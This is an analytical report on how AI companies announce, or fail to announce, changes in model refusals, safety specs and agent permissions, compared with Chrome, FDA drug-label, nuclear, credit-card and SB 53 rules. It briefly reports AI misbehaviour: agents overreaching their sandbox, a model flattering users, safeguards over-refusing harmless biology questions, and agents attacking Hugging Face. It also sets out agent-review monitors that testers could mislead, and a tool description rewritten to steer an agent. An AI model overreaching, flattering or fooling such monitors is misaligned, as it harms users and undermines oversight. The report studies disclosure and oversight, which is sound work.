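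Developers can request some OpenAI models by the name of a fixed snapshot or by an alias that OpenAI can switch to a different snapshot. On January 13, 2026, for instance, OpenAI switched the alias gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, from the October 6, 2025 snapshot to the December 15 snapshot. It had released the December snapshot four weeks earlier, so developers could test it before the switch. OpenAI also gave the full name of the October snapshot so that developers could keep using it. Google had not offered that option when it redirected its dated Gemini name.

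OpenAI manages the aliases for ChatGPT's everyday models differently. It released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on the same day as GPT-5.3 Instant, and wrote in the changelog only that the alias points to the snapshot then used in ChatGPT. An app that used the GPT-5.2 alias would not have moved to GPT-5.3 automatically, because the alias included the version number. But on March 16, OpenAI pointed gpt-5.3-chat-latest to a newer version. Developers had to look in ChatGPT's release notes to learn that this version had a different tone and fewer teasing phrases at the end of its answers. The scores in the system card came from the February 26 version.

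In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an alias without a number, chat-latest. It updated the model behind this alias on June 24 and again on August 6. The changelog entries for these updates don't describe a change in behavior, and the release notes have no entry for either date. A developer who used chat-latest knew that the model had changed but could not learn from the changelog or the release notes whether it refused more or less than before.

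OpenAI warns developers that it will update this alias regularly and recommends other models for finished products. Those models are more stable but can still change. In March 2026, OpenAI corrected a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images without changing the model's name. It said the fix might improve image understanding and that developers did not need to act. Such a note is proportionate if the effect is as small as OpenAI expected, but developers have to trust the company's estimate.

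The model names are also less informative than they used to be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the default snapshot the same name as the model, gpt-6-astra, so a developer who sees that name in software cannot tell from it alone whether it identifies a fixed version.

### Why version numbers miss a relaxed refusal

Many software developers number their releases using semantic versioning, a convention written by GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner. A version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1, called major, minor and patch. Developers raise the patch number after fixing a bug, the minor number after adding a feature, and the major number after making a change that could break programs that use the software. A program built for version 2.4.1 should therefore keep working with 2.4.2 and 2.5.0, but might fail with 3.0.0. Many tools rely on this convention to install minor and patch updates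 automatically, but not major ones.

The convention depends on how it defines "broken". For most software, a change breaks something when it alters the form of the exchange between two programs, such as the names of commands or the type of data returned. A language model's refusal and its answer have the same form, because both are text.

Suppose a tutoring app sends students' questions to a model and displays the replies. Version 2.4.1 of the model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home, but the next version explains it. The app still works, since it sends the same request and displays the text it receives. The model's developer could call the new version 2.5.0, since the model can do something new. If the developer considered the old refusal a mistake, as OpenAI did with the "unnecessary" refusals of GPT-5.2 Instant, it could even call the new version 2.4.2. In either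 case, the tutoring company's tools might install the update without anyone's approval.

A new refusal can go unnoticed in the same way. When Gemini stopped responding to trauma survivors, Darcy's software still received text from the model. But people who need an answer and get a refusal tend to complain quickly. A student who gets the dangerous explanation may not tell anyone, and the tutoring company would discover the change only if it had sent the model a request it expected the model to refuse.

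If a company included refusals in its definition of compatibility and raised the major version number whenever they changed, nearly every update would be a major one, because almost any retraining changes how a model answers some borderline requests. Developers would learn to ignore the number. The company would first have to decide which refusals matter and how large a change must be to count.

OpenAI's model numbers do not follow semantic versioning. In November 2025, OpenAI changed the default amount of reasoning from "medium" in GPT-5 to "none" in GPT-5.1. A developer who switched models without choosing a reasoning setting would get a model that reasoned less before answering, although only the second number had changed. The numbers do not rank the models by ability either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding work and describes GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper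 model that comes close to it.

### Finding the changes in a rewritten Model Spec

OpenAI identifies versions of its Model Spec by date instead of number and publishes a changelog with them. Readers still had a lot to work out for themselves after the October 29, 2026 rewrite, which reorganized the whole document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant."

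These changes make an automatic comparison much less useful. A comparison tool typically marks every line where a word differs, so the new name alone would cause it to mark sentences throughout the document. It may also show a moved paragraph as a deletion and an addition, even if the text is the same. A reader then has to work out which marked passages changed in meaning.

Mowshowitz had a document made to compare the two versions and published an analysis five days after the rewrite. OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, often a few words at a time. Mowshowitz found that the absolute prohibitions had not changed and that the two versions were similar in practice. But OpenAI had revised its explanation of the top-level rules' purpose, putting less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. It had also removed whole sections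 telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI classed these as style guidance, but Mowshowitz disagreed that they were only matters of style.

Even a short list can take some work to compare across versions. The October 2025 Spec divided the sources of risk into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one lists third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. OpenAI (2025) had already listed malicious instructions hidden in a website as a danger under misaligned goals, so third-party manipulation only looks like a new concern. A reader would have to open the older document and read past the headings to discover that OpenAI had moved this risk.

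The rule on side effects, which users can now override, was the clearest formal loosening in the rewrite. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, mentions only that the company "expanded guidance on controlling and communicating side effects." That is accurate, but it sounds like a tightening. The changelog line that Mowshowitz quotes is more precise, saying that the change "makes" the rule "a user-level principle." Readers can recognize this as a loosening only if they know the rule's previous level and what the new one means.

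A reader who gets that far learns only what OpenAI is aiming for, so a developer who wants to know whether an agent will now delete files more readily still has to test the agent.

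## How software asks before it takes wider permissions

Changes in permissions are easier to detect than changes in what a model refuses, because a browser or phone keeps a record of what each program may do, such as read web pages or use the camera. When a new version requests more permissions, the browser can stop it and ask the user for approval. Companies that sell AI agents face a similar choice about whether to ask users before widening what an agent may do on its own.

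### Chrome's rule for extensions

Extensions are small programs that add features to Google's Chrome browser, such as ad blocking or password storage. Each one lists the permissions it needs, and the user accepts them at installation. If an update adds a permission serious enough to carry a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. If an update removes a permission, Chrome installs it without a prompt. Similarly, a phone app must get the user's permission before it first uses the camera or the user's location.

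In *Chrome is disabling the extension after update*, Vipul (2017) asked on a developer forum whether it was normal for Chrome to disable an extension after an update. Devlin Cronin, another participant, replied that it was, for security and privacy reasons. Someone might install a simple color picker and forget about it. Without this safeguard, the extension's owner could later give it access to every page that person visits.

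Chrome requires consent when an extension gains a significant permission, but not when it loses one. *Extension Permissions*, a technical document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser compares the warnings attached to the old and new permissions. Permission to store data carries no warning, so adding it doesn't disable an extension. Adding access to a user's most visited sites doesn't disable it either if the extension can already read the whole browsing history.

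Chrome checks an update against every permission the user has granted and not revoked, including those the extension has since dropped, so an extension can regain a permission without a new prompt. If version 1 could read browsing history, version 2 dropped that permission and version 3 restores it, anyone who installed version 1 gets no new prompt.

Developers can also lose users because of the prompts. Maddock lost about 50,000 after an update, though Maddock thought most of them had probably stopped using the extension long before. The developer had only wanted the extension to allow pop-ups on websites, but the permission also covered location, microphone and camera. Google requires developers to give a reason for each permission, but it did not show those reasons to the users it asked to accept them. The security company IronVest published its own explanation, *Why did Chrome disable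 the extension?*, which says that one new permission lets its extension check downloaded files for malicious content and another lets it scan users' other extensions.

Chrome can apply the rule automatically because Google defined the permissions and wrote the warnings. The extension's developer does not get to decide whether an update counts as an increase in permissions. OpenAI's disputed revision of its self-harm rules had no similar outside test to determine whether it loosened them.

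### Secure defaults and loosening guides

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also advises software makers to treat loosening security settings differently from tightening them. Many products come with weak security settings and a "hardening guide" that explains how to strengthen them. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which CISA published with US and foreign partners in October 2023, points out that many customers don't know these guides exist. Attackers can also read the guides to learn which features are insecure.

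CISA and its partners recommend that companies ship products with the safe settings already on and provide a "loosening guide" that explains in plain language which settings a customer might relax and what risk each change brings. The customer's senior executives should then weigh that risk against business needs. For tightening, the agencies want companies to put security ahead of continuity and remove insecure features "even if it means causing breaking changes."

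The agencies state that their guidance also covers AI models. It is voluntary, though, and a loosening guide is meant for customers who are considering changing a setting themselves. If an AI company relaxes the default for everyone, customers have no decision to make and no reason to open a guide, so the company would have to send them the explanation.

### Google's email about Gemini on Android

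In June 2025, Google emailed Android users to say that from July 7, its AI assistant, Gemini, would be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off." People who didn't want this could turn it off in the settings, and features they had already turned off would stay off.

Many readers could not tell what the change meant. Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) pointed out that Google gave no steps for opting out and did not explain "help you use," which could have meant dialing a number on request or reading private messages. *No thanks* (2025), by the security company Malwarebytes, found it contradictory that Gemini would get access whatever the user's setting, yet features that were off would remain off.

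Those two statements refer to different settings. Gemini Apps Activity controls whether Google saves a user's chats to an activity log and may use them to improve its products, which can include human review. A separate list controls which apps Gemini can use. 9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a ‘concerning’ privacy change* explains that turning off the activity setting used to disable the four app connections too. After July 7, a person could have Gemini send a text without letting Google save the request to the activity log, although Google would still store the chat for up to 72 hours.

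Google gave this explanation to Android Authority on June 26 and to Malwarebytes in July. It called the update "good for users" and gave the address of the page where users could disconnect apps. Android Authority concluded that there was no major reason to worry.

The update gave users more privacy for the same features, but it was also a loosening. Someone who had turned off the activity setting and never looked at the list of apps had, in effect, kept Gemini out of their messages. On July 7 the connection would start working unless they acted. A rule like Chrome's would have required Google to leave it off until they accepted. Malwarebytes similarly asked Google to announce new features and explain how people who want them can turn them on.

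The notice reached people directly and almost two weeks ahead, which is better than the notice given for most changes to refusals at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But it did not explain that the two settings were separate, and doing so would have prevented much of the confusion. The 2025 email also did not mention encryption, which users might have wanted to know about. Google now states on its help page *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* that messages created with Gemini do not have end-to-end encryption, the protection that lets only the sender and recipient read them.

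### Coding agents that ask less often

Coding agents can ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before it changed a file or ran a command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Some users avoided the prompts with an option called "dangerously skip permissions."

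Anthropic's alternative was auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At first, developers had to switch auto mode on, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. On August 7, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for customers on three plans.

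| Claude Code users | Starting mode from August 14 | What Anthropic planned to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team, no default chosen | Auto mode | A notice inside the product |
| Pro, Max and Team, different default chosen | Unchanged unless they agree to switch | Possibly a one-time prompt |
| Team, default set by an administrator | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Enterprise | Unchanged at first | A notice to administrators before any change |

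Anthropic gave a week's notice of this loosening, unlike the biology update to Fable 5 that it released the same day. It also let people keep a choice they had already made, so the change mattered most for those who hadn't made one. Vonk (2026), who had switched to auto mode in June knowing what it did, observed in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it."

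Anthropic argued that the new default was safer than the old one. By August the approval rate stood at 97 percent. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

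Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Adding the testers' review would have stopped only six more, though they were working in an artificial environment and might have taken more care with their own files.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap could partly reflect different kinds of work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more done when an agent doesn't stop to ask. Still, the experiment is good evidence that asking users to approve every action protects them much less than it appears to.

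The same update tightened permissions for some users. By June, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules and checks the commands they would have allowed. A user whose rule allowed every Python command could therefore see Claude Code block one for the first time.

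In its announcement, Anthropic warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning systems in live use. This is close to what CISA wants in a loosening guide. But the warning comes near the end of a post with a listed reading time of 16 minutes, and someone who saw only the notice inside Claude Code may never have read it.

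In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar but optional feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's computer, and normally asks the user before going beyond it. With Auto-review, a second agent decides instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex asked to leave the sandbox for 720 of them, the reviewing agent approved 713, and only three ended with a question to the user. In tests, the reviewer stopped about 90 percent of actions in which an agent overreached. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it, and the company warns against treating it as a guarantee.

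OpenAI made Auto-review optional, so users who never open the settings still get the old prompts and the fatigue they cause. If Anthropic's results also hold for Codex, asking for consent may have left these users less safe than changing the default and announcing it would have.

OpenAI has also tightened Codex, warning users before it removed "full-auto," a shortcut that let Codex work in its sandbox without approval prompts. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that many automated scripts used the shortcut although OpenAI had never listed it in the program's help text. OpenAI added the warning in version 0.128 for people who ran Codex from scripts, and removed the shortcut completely in an early build of version 0.152. Chrome doesn't warn users when an extension gives up a permission, because its rule protects them from unwanted access, but developers need notice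 before they lose a permission their scripts depend on.

### Tools that change after approval

Agents also use tools that other organizations run. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software. A program called a server sends the agent's software a list of the tools it offers, such as a database search, with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so new wording can change what the agent does even if the name stays the same.

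Suppose a company approves a tool that emails a weekly sales summary to its staff. The tool's operator later rewrites the tool's description to tell the model to attach customer records. The model now uses the tool for a purpose the company didn't approve.

Under the July 2026 version of the standard in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that supports change notices should alert subscribed software when its list of tools changes. The standard doesn't specify whether a new description for an existing tool counts as a change, and it doesn't require the agent's software to ask the user again.

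The Model Context Protocol instead relies mainly on approval at the time of use. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the software show what it is about to send. In the example, an attentive employee could notice the customer records and refuse. But someone who approves almost every prompt might not notice them, and someone using an automatic mode might see no prompt at all.

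A notice sent from one program to another may not reach anyone, either. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, users complained that new tools failed to appear during a session because Cursor did not act on these notices. The same failure could keep a user from learning that a tool had changed.

An agent's software could save the tool description a user approved and ask again whenever the text changes, but it would then interrupt people for corrected typos as well as new capabilities. Chrome avoids this problem because it compares a fixed set of warnings, whereas MCP server operators can describe tools in their own words. Software could more easily detect a new input field, or a change from reading data to modifying it, if servers declared these details in a standard form that users had reason to trust.

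### Administrators and end users

In an organization, the person who accepts a permission is often not the person it affects. In July 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 from searching to sending email, managing calendars and editing files. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a Microsoft administrator at the customer had to consent to the new permissions, and then an administrator had to enable the tools. Until both steps were complete, the search functions worked as before. This is less disruptive than Chrome's rule, which disables the whole extension until the user responds.

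The two approvals protect the organization, but neither comes from the employee whose mailbox Claude can now use. An administrator needs the full list of permissions and time to compare it with company policy, while the employee needs to know that Claude can send mail from their account and whether it will ask first. Auto mode raises the same problem. Garner Health, a customer named in Anthropic's August announcement, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through centrally managed settings, so they depended on their employer to explain it.

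Anthropic also asks some customers for consent but not others. According to its help pages, Claude's built-in browser is on by default for most Team and Enterprise customers, but in organizations that have enabled the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, it stays off until an owner turns it on. In organizations that apply this configuration to Claude Code, Anthropic keeps manual approval as the usual starting mode.

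Claude's browser extension requires prompts for the most important actions, whatever mode the user has chosen. According to Anthropic's guide to the extension, Claude must get explicit permission before it changes permission settings or grants an authorization. People who see fewer prompts overall may read these more carefully, though Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

Administrators who read only the release notes would still miss an important change. On October 22, Anthropic updated its August post to say that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organizations. By mid-November, the release notes for those apps did not mention this change, although they did cover a new way to track spending by project.

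## The US drug-label rule, which treats stronger and weaker warnings differently

Chrome lets an extension give up a permission freely but asks the user before the extension gains one. US law makes a similar distinction for prescription drugs. A drug company can strengthen a warning on its label right away, but it needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weaken one.

A drug's label includes both the sticker on the bottle and the package insert, where doctors and patients can read what the drug treats, how to use it and what harm it can cause. The FDA approves the exact text along with the drug, so anyone can compare a later version with the approved one.

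### How long a company has to wait

The rule, 21 CFR 314.70 in the Code of Federal Regulations, is titled *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. An NDA is a new drug application, the file on which the FDA bases its approval. A company must tell the FDA about every change beyond what the approved application allows, but the waiting time varies.

| Change | When the company may go ahead |
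|---|---|
| Weaken or remove a warning | After FDA approval |
| Add or strengthen a warning | Once the FDA receives the filing |
| Strengthen a dosage instruction to make the drug safer to use | Once the FDA receives the filing |
| Delete a false or unsupported claim that the drug works | Once the FDA receives the filing |
| Make an editorial correction to the label | At once, with a report in the next annual report |
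| Add a quality check in manufacturing | Once the FDA receives the filing |
| Relax a test criterion to match an official book of drug standards | 30 days after the FDA receives the filing |
| Make most other changes to the approved specifications | After FDA approval |

A drug company must normally get FDA approval before it changes a label. There are only a few exceptions, and most are for changes that make the label more cautious. Bexis, a lawyer who defends drug companies and blogs on the subject, quotes the FDA's 1985 explanation. Substantive label changes can affect the agency's earlier conclusion that a drug is safe and effective, so it wants to review them in advance. But a new warning may be information that "should be immediately conveyed to the user."

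The FDA also treats tighter and looser manufacturing controls differently. A company that adds a test to catch impure batches can start selling the drug made under the new process as soon as the FDA receives the filing. If it drops a test to match the official standards, it must wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop it by saying that the change needs full approval or that information is missing.

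However, the rule sorts most manufacturing changes by how much they could affect the drug's quality. Manufacturers need approval for changes with "substantial" potential to harm quality, usually wait 30 days for those with "moderate" potential, and list those with "minimal" potential in the annual report. The rule therefore combines an asymmetric norm with a materiality norm.

The company also has to describe the change fully to the FDA whether it strengthens or weakens the warning, although a stronger warning reaches patients sooner.

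### Limits on the fast route

The FDA has allowed some label changes to take effect before approval since 1965, and has narrowed this exception several times. *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) limited it to changes based on "newly acquired information," which is information that the company has not already submitted and that reveals a new type of risk, or a more severe or frequent one than earlier submissions did. A new analysis of old data can qualify, and so can a report that the company has had for years but never sent to the FDA.

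The company also needs evidence, though not proof, that the drug causes the harm. The warnings section requires "reasonable" evidence of a causal link, and the list of adverse reactions requires "some basis to believe" that one exists.

Companies generally can't use the fast route to change Highlights, the label's summary of the information doctors most need when prescribing. A company can add a warning to the body of the label immediately, but the part a busy doctor is most likely to read stays the same until the FDA approves a change, requests one or waives the restriction.

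In a 2013 proposal in the Federal Register, the FDA called this exclusion "an unnecessary impediment" to prompt communication of the most important safety changes. It proposed to relax the exclusion and to create a web page listing every fast-route change still under review, along with its supporting evidence. As of August 2026, the text of the rule included neither proposal.

### The dispute over too many warnings

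The FDA said its 2008 limits only put its existing practice in writing. But in several of the roughly 20 comments it received, critics argued that the change would make it harder for companies to warn people.

The FDA argued that excessive warnings could deter people from using a drug they need or "overshadow more important warnings." If a label lists dozens of speculative harms, a doctor may miss the one that matters for their patient. The agency therefore treats its labeling standards as both a floor and a ceiling, so a company can break the law by adding an unsubstantiated warning as well as by omitting a necessary one. Too much caution causes a similar problem in AI, as when Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless biology questions.

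The consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA to withdraw the proposal. In its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings*, two of the group's doctors argued that evidence of causation ranges from weak to nearly conclusive, but that companies tend to treat it as either present or absent and dismiss reports of harm as proving nothing. They wrote that a causal standard would give companies a respectable reason to delay.

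In the letter, Public Citizen also accepted "reasonable evidence" as the threshold for requiring companies to warn, but wanted them to be free to warn earlier, on weaker evidence. The FDA refused to set two thresholds, replying that its standard did not require certainty and that many kinds of evidence could meet it.

Public Citizen's best-known example was Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks and strokes. Its maker negotiated with the FDA over the label for at least 14 months while patients went without the warning. This delay is a good argument for a fast route but weaker evidence against the causal standard, because the letter does not show that the standard would have prevented the company from warning sooner.

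Another example, the diabetes drug Rezulin, raises doubts about whether stronger warnings protect patients. The FDA repeatedly strengthened the label's instructions to monitor patients for liver damage, but later research found that doctors had barely changed their practices. Public Citizen wanted evidence that a warning had failed in this way to count as new information, and the FDA agreed.

The two sides were also arguing about lawsuits. Bexis wrote that defense lawyers were "frankly thrilled" with the proposal, because a company that cannot add a warning without approval has a better defense if a patient sues because the warning was missing.

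### How the freedom to warn created liability

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an antinausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. Phenergan's label warned about gangrene, but not specifically about the danger of injecting the drug this way. Giving it through an intravenous drip would have almost eliminated the risk.

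A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for an earlier settlement with the clinic. Wyeth argued that a state court could not hold it liable for using a label the FDA had approved. Federal law overrides state law when a company cannot obey both, and Wyeth said it could not have changed the label on its own.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), six of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected that defense. The fast route had allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for approval. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which Wyeth could have analyzed to support a stronger warning. The Court held that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times." Wyeth could have escaped liability by offering "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change, but it had none.

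The FDA had created the fast route so that companies could warn patients quickly. After *Wyeth*, if a company failed to use that route, plaintiffs could cite it in court as proof that the company could have warned patients.

Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs. A generic manufacturer must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen a warning on its own, so patients generally cannot sue it for an inadequate warning. A patient's right to sue could therefore depend on which version the pharmacist supplied. The FDA estimated in 2013 that about 80 percent of drugs dispensed were generic. Its proposal that year would have let generic manufacturers use the fast route, but the current rule does not include that change either.

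The Court explained what counts as "clear evidence" in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019, reproduced by FindLaw). More than 500 people had sued Merck after taking its osteoporosis drug Fosamax and breaking a thighbone. Merck pointed out that the FDA had refused its 2008 request to add a warning about "stress fractures." The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. It also held that judges, not juries, decide whether the company has shown this.

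That test did not end the Fosamax cases. An appeals court found the FDA's refusal ambiguous because the agency might have doubted the evidence or merely objected to the wording, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look*, 2025).

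Pesticide manufacturers have more protection than drug manufacturers. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a 2026 case about the weedkiller Roundup, the Court ruled 7–2 that people cannot sue a manufacturer under state law for failing to warn if it used the federally approved label. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that the decision depended on a clause in the pesticide law that bars states from adding labeling requirements. Congress never passed such a clause for prescription drugs.

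In these cases, a manufacturer's liability for a missing warning depended largely on whether it had the power to add one. An AI company can add a warning to its chatbot whenever it likes, so its position is more like Wyeth's than a generic manufacturer's.

### Nuclear security plans and credit card terms

The US also has stricter rules for weakening nuclear security than for strengthening it. Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, a company licensed to store spent nuclear fuel needs the agency's approval before it makes its physical security plan less effective. It can make other changes to the plan without approval but must report them within two months.

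The company must decide which changes make the plan less effective, much as OpenAI decides whether a revision of its Model Spec loosens a rule. Regulators can limit disputes by defining the terms. For emergency plans at plants licensed under newer rules, the Code of Federal Regulations defines a "reduction in effectiveness" and the emergency functions that a plan must preserve.

Nuclear operators report these changes to the regulator, because publicizing a weakened defense could help an attacker. But the regulator did notify the public when it proposed loosening its own requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would make it easier for companies to update security plans for spent fuel and would require fewer submissions. The agency invited comments for a month and published a copy of the rules with every change marked.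 Mowshowitz had to have a similar comparison made to follow OpenAI's October rewrite of the Model Spec.

The agency says security would remain adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists. Early notice gave critics a specific text to oppose before it took effect.

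Since the Credit Card Act of 2009, credit card issuers have had to notify customers directly 45 days before raising interest rates or making other significant changes in terms, as a Federal Register (2010) notice explains. Customers can use that time to pay off a balance or find another card. The detailed rule in the Code of Federal Regulations exempts some changes from the 45 days' notice, including reductions in charges and some unwelcome changes, such as suspending a customer's future borrowing.

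The credit card rule protects customers from changes that leave them worse off, whether or not they make anything more dangerous. Applied to AI, it would often require notice of a tightening. Google would have had to warn Jack Darcy 45 days before Gemini began refusing to process survivors' accounts. Anthropic could have announced its looser biology safeguards the day they took effect, because most customers gained from them. A rule modeled on drug labels would have let Google act at once and made Anthropic wait. Lawmakers who want an asymmetric rule for AI would first have to decide whether to protect customers from losing a service or the public from a more dangerous one.

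### How far the comparison with AI goes

The drug rule works partly because the FDA has approved a baseline. A company cannot avoid review by calling a reorganized label a clarification, since any substantive change needs approval unless it fits an exception. Under a similar default, OpenAI would have needed approval for its February 2025 revision of the self-harm rules unless it could show that the revision made them stricter. The family's lawyers would not have had to prove that it loosened them. But an AI company usually writes the baseline itself and can replace it at will.

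Even with an approved text, people can disagree about whether a change strengthens a warning. Merck's proposed warning about stress fractures would have added words to the Fosamax label. When Merck proposed similar language again, the FDA objected that most doctors consider stress fractures minor, so the warning would have understated the danger of a broken thighbone. The FDA could settle the matter by rejecting the wording, but nobody had that role when OpenAI and the Raines' lawyers disagreed about the Model Spec.

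The FDA also reviews stronger warnings after they take effect, and can reject one that is misleading. An AI law that copied the fast route without this review would let companies tighten their models immediately, with nobody checking whether the new refusals were justified. Darcy could complain to Google but had no regulator to ask for a review.

The biggest difference is that a new warning changes only the drug's label, while a new refusal changes what the model does. A doctor who has read the warning can usually still prescribe the drug. A user who gets a refusal loses the answer, which is more like a pharmacy ceasing to stock the drug. The closest AI equivalent of a stronger label would be a notice that the model gives unreliable advice about, say, drug interactions. A company could publish that at once without taking anything from its users.

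The manufacturing half of the rule is a better precedent for changes in an AI model's behavior, because it covers changes to the product itself. It requires a company to assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing the drug, even when the change is meant as an improvement. OpenAI could have applied the same principle to the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. It released that update without testing specifically for sycophancy.

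Waiting periods are harder to transfer to AI models, which change much faster than drug labels. In a study of safety-related label changes made in 2010, the FDA found that the median change came 11 years after the drug's approval. OpenAI updated the model behind its chat-latest alias twice in about six weeks in the summer of 2026. A 30-day wait before the second update would have taken up most of the time between the two.

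## What AI laws require when a model or a safety policy changes

Unlike the drug-label rule, the main laws on frontier AI in California and the European Union require companies to report a change if it is large or risky enough, whether it loosens or tightens safety behavior. They leave much of that judgment to the company. New York has a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Congress is considering federal bills.

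A hypothetical update makes these rules easier to compare. A company with billions of dollars in revenue offers a frontier model in the US and the EU. In December 2026, the company relaxes its biology classifier so that questions about growing viruses in a laboratory reach the model instead of going to a weaker one. The model's weights and name stay the same. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 worked the same way, except that it kept the limits on virology.

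### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

Two kinds of change trigger disclosure. The first is the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time of release. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, the report must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk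 assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

The law requires each large developer to explain in its frontier framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, but sets no threshold itself. A company could therefore count changes to classifiers, or count only further training.

The second trigger is a "material modification" to the framework itself. A large developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification" either. The deadline runs from the change, so a company could follow a looser policy for almost a month before disclosing it, and the same deadline applies to a stricter one.

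Both triggers are part of SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Adam Raine's parents would therefore have learned nothing from the required risk summaries about how ChatGPT handled self-harm.

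A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "high," and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance." If OpenAI changed the wording to match its reading, it could start the same kind of dispute as it did with its February 2025 revision of the self-harm rules.

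Californians learn much less about changes a company makes only inside its own laboratories. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards from models during training and experiments. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. SB 53 would not require a public transparency report for removing a safeguard from an unreleased model, because the company has not deployed it to anyone outside.

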